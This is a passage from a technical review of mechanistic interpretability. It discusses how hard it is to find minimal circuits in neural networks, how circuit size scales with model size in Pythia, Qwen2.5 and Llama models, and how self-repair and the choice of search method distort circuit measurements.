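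*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) reports a similar gap for a digit classifier. The classifier is a decision tree rather than a neural network, and Simas removed parts of the image rather than parts of the model. Each image has 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 held-out images, but the minimum for all 4.3 billion possible images was 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two images that differ only in that block and receive different predictions.

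Simas also proved that checking whether a single input is removable can be hard when a compact logical circuit defines the system. The problem is coNP-complete, so a "no" answer is quick to check (two conflicting images are enough), but a "yes" answer may not be. The digit classifier was manageable because a decision tree divides the images into boxes and gives each box one prediction, so Simas could compare boxes instead of checking billions of images.

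### Quasi-minimal circuits and what ACDC finds

Adolfi and colleagues looked for a weaker goal that a fast method could always reach, and proposed the quasi-minimal circuit. This circuit reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron known to change that output when removed. Its other neurons may be useless.

The method is a binary search, like looking up a word by repeatedly opening a dictionary halfway. In the friendship network it could go as follows, with the people listed before the friendships:

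1. Removing none of the 11 middle neurons leaves the output at 1, and removing them all makes it 0.
2. Removing the first five, who are all the people, gives 0, so the search tries fewer.
3. Removing Ann and Ben leaves only two active friendships, and the output is still 0.
4. Removing Ann alone leaves three, Ben–Cara, Cara–Dan and Dan–Eve, and the output is 1.

The circuit without Ann works, but removing Ben as well breaks it, so Ben is a breaking point. The circuit without Ann has 12 neurons, although 8 would be enough. Three of the 12 represent Ann's friendships, which do nothing without her.

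Binary search needs few tests even on a large model. With edges as components, it would take about 15 tests on GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and 22 on CodeLlama-13B's 3.9 million. But the resulting circuit could contain nearly the whole model. Ordering the components better, such as by using gradients to put unimportant ones first, would tend to give smaller circuits but wouldn't guarantee them.

ACDC, which tests components one at a time, usually gets further. Its procedure, applied to the friendship network's neurons in the same order, would drop Ann, keep the other four people and then drop Ann's three friendships, leaving 9 neurons. No further removal would be possible, and reaching the 8-neuron circuit would require putting Ann back. If the procedure had tried Dan and Eve first, it would have found the 8-neuron circuit.

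ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it cannot always find the smallest circuit unless P equals NP. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this explains some familiar complaints that its circuits can contain unnecessary parts, fail on other data and vary between tasks and settings. The explanation fits but is probably incomplete, because Conmy and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC when they changed the metric or the replacement values, which changes the problem ACDC is solving.

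*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes two levels between quasi-minimal and smallest. In one of its examples, a network has three hidden neurons that each output x for an input x between 0 and 1. The network computes the first minus the second plus the third, which is x. Removing the first or third neuron changes the output to 0, and removing the second changes it to 2x, so a method that removes one neuron at a time stops immediately. But the first two neurons cancel each other, so removing both leaves the output correct.

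| Kind of minimal circuit | What must be true | Example | Tests needed for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one known component breaks it | 12-neuron friendship circuit | about log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | all three neurons above | up to about n²/2 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination breaks it | 9-neuron friendship circuit | n, under a condition |
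| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | 8-neuron friendship circuit | no fast general method known |

The condition for subset-minimal circuits is that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The friendship network meets this condition because none of its neurons counteracts another. Transformers often don't meet it. For example, GPT-2 small's negative name mover heads lower the correct answer's logit in the IOI task, so adding one to a circuit can move the circuit's output away from the full model's.

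### What the theorems imply for trained networks

The hardness results assume that P does not equal NP, which most experts believe but no one had proved as of December 2026. They are also worst-case results, which is a bigger reason for caution. They imply that any fast method must fail on some networks, but the networks in the proofs are built to encode puzzles, and training on text may never produce anything like them.

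Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have some structure, such as redundancy, that makes circuits easier to find, but they write that the evidence so far "speaks against this". They cite experiments in which existing methods found circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary, or gave inconsistent results. They also point out that if many circuits produce the same behaviour, finding one gets easier, but the circuits are then competing explanations.

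Their evidence shows that current methods sometimes fail, but not that trained networks are hard cases. A method can also fail because its gradients are poor approximations or because the researcher used too few prompts. The tests by Mueller and colleagues provide evidence on the other side, since EAP-IG's circuits for IOI in Llama-3.1 8B were almost perfectly faithful over a wide range of sizes. However, nobody knows whether those circuits were close to the smallest possible.

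The theorems also require a circuit to match the model's yes-or-no output exactly. Researchers who study language models usually accept a circuit that recovers most of a logit difference, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether tolerating some error in the output makes the problem easier. Researchers can also search over larger components, such as attention heads instead of neurons. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons but only 144 attention heads, so searching over heads is a much smaller problem, though it may give a less precise explanation.

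It is hard in general to determine whether a behaviour would survive the removal of any combination of components from a suspected group. Adolfi and colleagues showed that the problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable when it is limited to a given input and a small group. For example, GPT-2 small's eight backup name movers have only 256 possible combinations, so a researcher could test them all.

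These results don't give a scaling exponent for real models, because NP-completeness concerns how the effort of finding circuits grows on the worst networks of each size. We can't infer from them whether a trained model with 70 billion parameters is closer to the worst case than one with 124 million, or whether its circuits are larger.

### Circuits with a proof attached

Instead of testing a circuit on samples, researchers can prove that it works over a whole range of inputs. Hadad and colleagues did this with neural network verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's output for any input in a given region. They gave the full network and the circuit the same input and tried to prove with the verifier that the outputs could never differ by more than a set amount. They removed a component only if the proof still succeeded without it.

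They tried this on image classifiers commonly used to test verifiers. For the MNIST digits, the components were neurons, and for the other datasets they were convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns. The regions covered small pixel changes to given images. The table compares certified circuits with circuits found by testing samples. All the certified circuits stayed faithful throughout the region, as the method requires.

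| Dataset | Sampled: components | Sampled: time | Sampled: share faithful throughout | Certified: components | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 0.3 seconds | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 0.2 seconds | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 0.1 seconds | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

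More than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region on every dataset, so circuits that pass tests can be unfaithful in practice. Certified circuits were only 2% to 26% larger on average, but took thousands of times as long to find. They are also not global circuits in Adolfi and colleagues' sense, because the proof covers only images close to the ones the researchers chose.

Hadad and colleagues also certified that circuits keep working when the values replacing the removed components vary within a given range. Restoring one of those components to its normal value then can't break the circuit, but the proof needs the range to include every mixture of activations from different inputs. Under that condition, removing components one at a time gives a subset-minimal circuit.

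Hadad and colleagues also calculated a lower limit on circuit size. If removing a certain pair of components breaks the full network, every faithful circuit must contain at least one of the two. They collected many such sets and looked for the smallest group of components that includes a member of each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than that group. Finding the group is NP-complete, but existing solvers often manage it. In some runs, removing components one at a time produced a circuit of exactly that size, which proved it was the smallest, even though finding the smallest circuit is intractable in the worst case.

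Proofs can also cover a model's accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. The obvious way to prove accuracy is to run the model on every possible input, but this quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues used explanations of how the models work to write shorter proofs of a lower bound on accuracy, and tested them on models from 151 random seeds. Better explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small, apparently patternless errors in the explanation added up, because a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push in the same direction.

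Neither approach is close to working on a large language model. According to Hadad and colleagues, leading verifiers can handle networks with around a million parameters, mostly image models, but transformers remain a major challenge. Even GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is far beyond that size.

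## Whether the circuit for a given task grows faster than the model

To learn how large the circuits in trained models are, researchers have to pick a task, find its circuit in models of several sizes, and count the components. They can't work this out from the number of possible circuits or from the worst-case theorems.

### What super-linear growth would mean

The claim is that circuit size C grows as P^b, where P is the number of parameters and the scaling exponent b is above 1. If b is 1, a model ten times larger has a circuit ten times larger. If b is 1.2, the circuit is 16 times larger, and if b is 0.5 it is about three times larger. For any two models, the exponent is

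b = ln(C₂/C₁) / ln(P₂/P₁)

People who claim that the circuit for a given task grows faster than the model rarely give an exponent. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) calls scale arguably the field's most significant barrier because "the complexity of potential circuits grows exponentially". This is true of potential circuits, but a circuit that someone has found can't have more components than the model, so its size can't grow exponentially with the number of components in the model. The review offers no measurements of circuits that researchers have found.

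The choice of component also limits how fast a circuit can grow. When models are made deeper and wider in proportion, the numbers of heads and MLP neurons grow only as P^(2/3), so a circuit made of heads or neurons can't grow super-linearly forever. It can still do so over a wide range of model sizes: a circuit that starts with 1% of the heads and grows with b = 1.5 would need every head only once the model was about 250 times larger. The total number of edges grows as P^(4/3), so even a circuit that always used the same share of the edges would grow super-linearly.

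### Circuit sizes in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues made the first systematic measurement, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks that small models can do: IOI, subject-verb agreement, completing a range of years with a later year, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name (such as completing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he").

For each task, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG, looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance, and counted its heads and MLP blocks. Larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns.

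A correlation measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line, but not how steep the rise is relative to its starting value. The sizes of the made-up circuits in this table all correlate almost perfectly with model size.

| Circuit sizes at 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters | Correlation | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 101, 102, 104 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 10, 20, 40 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 16 | 0.99 | 2 |

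The paper's appendix plots the number of components at each stage of training but doesn't list the values or fit an exponent. The smallest Pythia model has 54 heads and MLP blocks in total and the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 1,056, so the number of components rises about 20-fold while parameters rise 40-fold. If a circuit used the same share of components in both models, its component count would scale with parameter count with an exponent of about 0.8. For an exponent of 1, it would have to use a larger share in the larger model.

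The correlations may be somewhat misleading. Tigges and colleagues averaged each model's circuit size over the whole of training, including stages when the model could not do the task. The 70-million-parameter model has the smallest IOI circuit, but it never learns IOI, so that circuit is not a smaller way of doing the task. The researchers also searched only for circuits with up to 5% of a model's edges. If any circuits reached that limit, their size would partly reflect how many edges the model has.

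### More heads doing the same jobs

Tigges and colleagues also checked whether larger models do IOI differently. They divided the task into three steps, much as Wang and colleagues had for GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, passing on that information, and making the right name more likely or the wrong one less likely. At each step, they compared the effect of the heads they could classify with the effect of all the heads that could have contributed. If a model used another method, unclassified heads would account for most of the effect.

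In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the classified heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step, and more than 70% at the last step. These shares stayed fairly steady through training, even when individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, with little effect on the model's performance.

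Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger models. All the models use copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a word that appeared earlier and that the model is already likely to predict. These heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they mostly lower the logit of the repeated name.

The larger circuits mainly contain more heads of the same kinds, and a researcher who has worked out what one name mover head does has a good idea of what the next five do. A circuit that grows from 10 heads to 30 but still has three steps is therefore less than three times as hard to understand.

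Finding all the heads may still get harder as models grow. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) counted a head as an induction head if it gave the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence at least 50 times as much attention as it would if it spread its attention evenly. A 124-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 had up to six such heads, the strongest at 681 times. Pythia-410M had 11, the strongest at only 203 times. One head in Pythia-410M attends mainly to the first token of the text, so sorting heads by their main behavior would not identify it as an induction head, but removing it alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test.

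Tigges and colleagues studied four tasks, all easy enough that larger models do them no better than mid-sized ones. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, so these results may not extend to the abilities that make large models useful.

### Parameters or number of heads

The parts of the Pythia models do not all grow in proportion. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only a third as many attention heads, each of them larger. Comparing the two can help test whether circuits grow with a model's parameters or with its number of components.

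*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. Given a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, the model should predict D. The circuits contained 30.9% of the edges in Pythia-70M but only 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B. Multiplying these shares by each model's number of possible edges, counted the same way as for GPT-2 small, gives approximate circuit sizes. The last column has Xu's counts of induction heads.

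| Model | Heads | Possible edges | Share in copying circuit | Edges in copying circuit | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 3,600 | 30.9% | 1,100 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 231,000 | 4.4% | 10,200 | 11 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 27,500 | 9.1% | 2,500 | 3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 231,000 | 2.8% | 6,500 | – |

Between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, both circuits shrink to about a quarter of their size. Pythia-1B's share of 9.1% appears to break the downward trend only because the model has so few edges. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, but the larger model's circuit has about a third fewer edges. In these models, the number of components predicts circuit size better than the number of parameters does. One possible explanation is that a larger head can do more of the computation by itself.

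From the smallest model to the largest, the copying circuit grows about sixfold while the model grows 20-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.6. But the exponent depends heavily on which two models are compared. It is about 1.3 from 70 million to 410 million parameters, −0.4 from 410 million to 1.4 billion, and 2.8 from 1 billion to 1.4 billion. Testing only the first or last pair would have suggested that the circuit grows faster than the model.

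The counts also depend on which tokens are tested and where the cutoff is set. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying rare tokens were systematically larger than circuits for copying common ones. Xu counts 3 heads in Pythia-1B at the standard cutoff of 50 times, 6 at 30 times, and 11 at 10 times. The 3 heads account for 94% of the measured effect, and the 11 account for all of it.

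Xu also tested two other models of about the same size. OLMo 1B had three induction heads, two of which accounted for nearly the whole effect. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token, had four. The count ranged from 3 to 11 in models from 124 million to 7 billion parameters and did not rise steadily with size.

Xu compared removing induction heads with removing other heads from the same layers. This rules out the possibility that removing any few heads from those layers would have done as much damage. The difference was less clear in some models. In OLMoE, removing the induction heads cut accuracy from 4.8% to zero, but removing random heads from the same layers cut it to 1.3%. Because the test used random tokens, the larger models' accuracy was only 1% to 5% before any heads were removed, which left little room to measure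 damage.

### Heads needed to break a task, up to 7 billion parameters

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The tasks were IOI, predicting the next token in a repeated random sequence (induction), and recalling facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took for the model to lose 80% of its performance.

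This count is the number of removals needed to break the behaviour, while the previous measurements gave the size of a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself. The two can differ greatly. Removing one component can break a behaviour that takes many components to reproduce, and backup heads can raise the number of removals even if a small circuit is enough to do the task.

The table gives the Pythia counts and the exponents calculated from them. The facts task has two versions, one with the 84 facts that all three models can recall and one with every fact that the model being measured can recall.

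| Task | 160M | 1.4B | 6.9B | Exponent, 1.4B to 6.9B | Exponent, 160M to 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Induction | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 0.15 | – |
| Facts all three models know | 135 | 50 | 93 | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| Facts each model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | −1.38 | −0.93 |

Pythia-6.9B has about 4.9 times as many parameters as Pythia-1.4B, but the induction count rose only from 22 heads to 28, and the count for shared facts from 50 to 93. If the counts had grown in proportion to parameters, they would have reached about 108 and 246. Pythia-6.9B also has 2.7 times as many heads in total, so both counts fell as a share of all heads, from 5.7% to 2.7% for induction and from 13% to 9% for shared facts.

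These exponents are well below 1, but each comes from only two models, and a difference of one head would change the IOI exponent a lot. If the comparison starts from the smallest model instead, the exponents for IOI and for the facts all three models know turn from positive to negative. Pythia-160M could not do the induction task in Venkatesh's test, so its induction entry doesn't describe a working circuit. On facts, it lost 80% of its performance only after 135 of its 144 heads were removed.

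The low counts for IOI may partly reflect weak performance, since a small preference for the right name may be easier to destroy than a large one. In Venkatesh's test, Pythia-6.9B's logit difference was 0.55, which makes the right name only about 1.7 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small's logit difference was 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' sentences.

The results for facts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Venkatesh reports that removing layer 16's heads from Pythia-6.9B eliminated its performance on the facts it knows, but that no single layer accounted for more than 30% on the shared facts. The shared facts are by definition a subset of the facts each model knows, so both results can be true only if Venkatesh scored the two versions differently. The fall from 36 heads to 4 is therefore weak evidence that factual recall becomes more concentrated in larger models.

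### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh's main conclusion is that the design of the attention heads matters more than model size. In Pythia, every head computes its own queries, keys and values (the values are the information a head copies from the positions it attends to). Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads each have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. A model must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text, so sharing them saves memory. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

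One removal was enough to cut the performance of each of the three Qwen2.5 models on IOI by 80%, and the table of results also gives one for facts. On induction, the same loss took two removals in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and six in both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models. The exponent relating the number of removals to model size is therefore 1 between the first two models and 0 between the last two.

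Venkatesh attributes this result to a bottleneck created by sharing, since removing one set of values disrupts every head that uses it. The counts for the two families are therefore in different units. Six removals in Qwen2.5-7B can disable up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 removed from Pythia-6.9B. They are also a larger share of what could be removed, at 6 of 112 sets of values (5.4%) compared with 28 of 1,024 heads (2.7%). On this task, the apparent advantage of grouped-query attention may come mostly from each removal taking away more.

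The single removals also may not have found circuits for these tasks at all. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads are in layer 0, the first layer, whose output is available to every later layer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has only two sets of values in that layer, so removing one disables half of the layer's attention, which could damage almost anything the model does.

As a control for IOI, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer and found no damage. This shows that removing a head elsewhere is harmless, but not that the layer-0 heads are specific to IOI. A better control would be to remove the other heads in layer 0, as Xu did for induction heads, or to test whether the same removal also ruins the model's predictions on unrelated text. Venkatesh interprets the same head dominating on easy and hard facts as a sign of stability, but a head that the model needs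 for everything would also dominate on both.

The evidence for a sudden change with size is also inconsistent. Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which factual recall depends on a single bottleneck. The paper's text lists eight removals for the 0.5-billion model, but its table lists one, the same as for the larger models. Other measurements do show a difference. Removing all the heads in layer 0 reduced accuracy on facts by 36% in the 0.5-billion model, compared with 97% and 93% in the two larger models.

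Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, their tokenizers and the prompts used for the facts test. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. The comparison between families is therefore only suggestive. Within each family, though, the counts don't support the claim that circuits grow faster than models.

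### Counting neurons instead of heads

Attention heads are large components, so a circuit with few heads could still involve many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The main task was subject-verb agreement, with four sentence patterns. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should be followed by "have", not "has".

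About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing only those neurons destroyed nearly all of the behaviour. A neuron counts more than once if it matters at more than one position in the sentence. The circuit is not a complete account of how the model does the task, because it leaves out attention heads, which carry information about the subject to the position of the verb.

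Earlier researchers had expected circuits of neurons to be much larger than this, partly because they had often used the numbers in an MLP block's output as the components, instead of the neurons inside it. For example, when a neuron that responds to plural subjects is active, it changes many of the 4,096 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream, so a researcher who counts those numbers may find thousands of components instead of one. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output numbers for the same task in the same model.

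Circuit size also depended on the scoring method. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues then used RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers at their current values. RelP made the circuits of neurons about as small as the circuits of features, and it needs one backward pass instead of ten.

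The count rises again if edges are the components. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. A description of the same behaviour can therefore have 200 parts or 100,000, depending on whether it lists neurons or the connections between them. This difference is much larger than any change with model size measured so far, so a series of measurements that counted different components in small and large models could give almost any exponent for how circuit size grows with model size.

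Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a task that takes two steps. They found 257 neurons with high scores for that one prompt and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another AI model had written. The 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in the capital group switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

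These experiments give good evidence about what 23 of the 257 neurons do, but leave the rest unexplained. Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

They repeated the subject-verb test on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In both, circuits of neurons were again much smaller than circuits of output numbers. But they plotted faithfulness against circuit size without giving a count for each model at a fixed level of faithfulness, so the results don't give an exponent. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion Pythia models out of their circuit search because it would have taken too much computing. None of the series with counts goes above about 7 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the same trends continue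 in models ten or a hundred times larger.

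## Why one behaviour can have many equally good circuits

Several different circuits may reproduce a behaviour equally well, and larger models can contain more of them. Researchers still often refer to "the" IOI circuit or "the" induction circuit, as if each behaviour had exactly one.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Counting circuits is intractable in general but feasible in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained multi-layer perceptrons on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly.

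They then looked for the logical steps each circuit might perform. A neuron's activation is a number, so reading it as true or false requires deciding which numbers count as true. Suppose a neuron's activation is the number of its two inputs, A and B, that are on. If 1 and 2 both count as true, the neuron computes "A or B". If only 2 counts, it computes "A and B". A reading is valid if the labels are consistent throughout the circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

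Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network. XOR has more than one algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues picked two candidates and tested them by changing activations and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. Such interventions are usually considered strong evidence for a mechanism, but here they didn't single out one algorithm.

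No network had exactly one valid explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the number of connections rose from 10 to 40, and the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The explanation counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Language models may be less ambiguous than networks trained on XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many circuits can easily produce the same outputs for all of them. Méloux and colleagues also found that networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations for each function, at least up to four functions, and a language model learns far more than four tasks.

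But the problem persisted in a larger network they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list every circuit in it, so they examined only the last layers, which had 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

### Backup components and self-repair

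Researchers can't list all the circuits in a language model, but they can see signs of alternative circuits when they ablate one component and others compensate, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of an attention layer's importance. The first is its direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top choice. The second is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. On 1,209 factual prompts, the fall was much smaller than the direct effect. When they ablated middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which often lower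 the top choice's logit, also lowered it less.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, in models up to Llama-7B. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution.

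Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for 30% of self-repair.

Apparent repair can also come from components that already opposed each other before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and, in response, a later component subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that seven heads involved in IOI oppose other components in this way, and that they already do so in the undamaged model. Similar opposition is common in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each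 Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, but not in GPT-2.

Whatever its cause, self-repair makes ablation scores misleading. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. A known backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Once the three main name movers are ablated, the figure rises to 94%. To find backups this way, researchers first have to know which heads to remove.

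Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches usually work despite repair, because repair is rarely complete and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when ablation understates their effect. Heads of borderline importance are more likely to be misclassified.

### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on IOI in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, starting with the most important. Removing ten heads does more damage in some models than in others, so they compared the models at the point where the removed heads' direct contributions to the logit difference added up to 0.5.

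In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network added back about 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 lost, so the right name ended up further ahead than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it added back only 0.12 of the 0.5. Repair therefore fell from about 110% of the damage to 24%. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in OPT, another model family.

Much of the difference came from copy-suppression heads. In the smallest model, these heads reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1, and by less when the retrieval heads were removed. In the largest model, they reduced it by only 0.2, so they could do little to compensate for the removal. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads mostly help in Pythia, possibly because they chose the heads by different criteria. Other attention heads also compensated less in the larger models.

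On this task, then, ablation scores are more accurate in larger models, which removes part of one obstacle to interpreting them. Stronger self-repair may also have raised the small models' counts in Venkatesh's head-removal tests. But self-repair can be strong in a large model too. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla compensated for about 70% of the damage on factual prompts, although that experiment ablated whole layers on a different task, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

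### Repeating the search in Pythia

A more direct test for multiple circuits is to repeat the same search and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for copying a repeated sequence. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a control group drawn from all four. They ran ACDC three times on each group in each of five Pythia models, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

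The circuits differed more in larger models. In Pythia-70M, about 70% of a circuit's edges appeared in all three runs on the same band, compared with 21–27% in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits for different bands differed slightly more than circuits for the same band, which could suggest that the model copies rare and common words differently.

Further tests found no good evidence of that. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues also pasted activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output matched the answer to the first prompt at least 94% of the time.

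To check that their tests could detect a real difference, researchers trained small transformers to use one of two mechanisms depending on the first token. In these models, the edges specific to one mechanism didn't help with the other.

The main tests gave similar results when repeated on subject-verb agreement. The table gives the average circuit size for each task. The last column shows how much of a copying circuit's accuracy remains when only the edges common to all five groups are kept.

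| Model | Possible edges | Edges in copying circuit | Edges in agreement circuit | Accuracy kept by common edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 410 | 30 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,410 | 99 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 3,550 | 133 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 910 | 151 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2,260 | 386 | 14% |

The edges common to all five groups do worse as models grow. But edges that appear in at least three of the five groups recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. This shared core contains the previous-token and induction heads that earlier researchers had linked to copying.

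These copying-circuit sizes are based on Bayat Makou and colleagues' own edge counts, in which each head has one input. The estimates in the previous section were based on three inputs per head and were nearly three times too large, but the growth from the smallest model to the largest is about the same either way.

Unlike the copying circuits, the agreement circuits get larger with every increase in parameters, even from Pythia-410M to Pythia-1B, although Pythia-1B has far fewer heads. From the smallest model to the largest, their scaling exponent is about 0.85, compared with 0.6 for copying. The number of heads therefore isn't always a better guide to circuit size than the number of parameters.

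### How search and evaluation choices change the result

ACDC's threshold strongly affects these sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose each model's threshold from a fixed list, and found that moving one step changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. For copying, Pythia-410M's threshold was one step stricter than Pythia-1.4B's, which alone could explain why the smaller model has the larger circuit.

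The search method also affects the measured circuit size. EAP-IG needed about 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover half of the model's accuracy in Pythia-70M, and about 5 times as many in Pythia-1.4B. With those larger circuits, the exponent for copying would be close to 1 instead of 0.6. These multiples are rough because only a few circuit sizes were tested, but they suggest that a method that gets less efficient on larger models can make circuits seem to grow faster than they do.

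Results also depend on which edges the experimenter keeps when testing a circuit. If a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, a strict test ablates all of A's outgoing edges that are not in the circuit. A looser and more common test keeps all of A's outgoing edges. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five groups reached about 12% accuracy on the strict test and 97% on the looser one. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, so the looser test is most misleading in the largest model, where circuits are hardest to check by hand.

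Comparisons between circuits can be just as fragile. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained 416-million-parameter transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They listed the ten most important attention heads in an ordinary model and in one where 75% of the weights were zero. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

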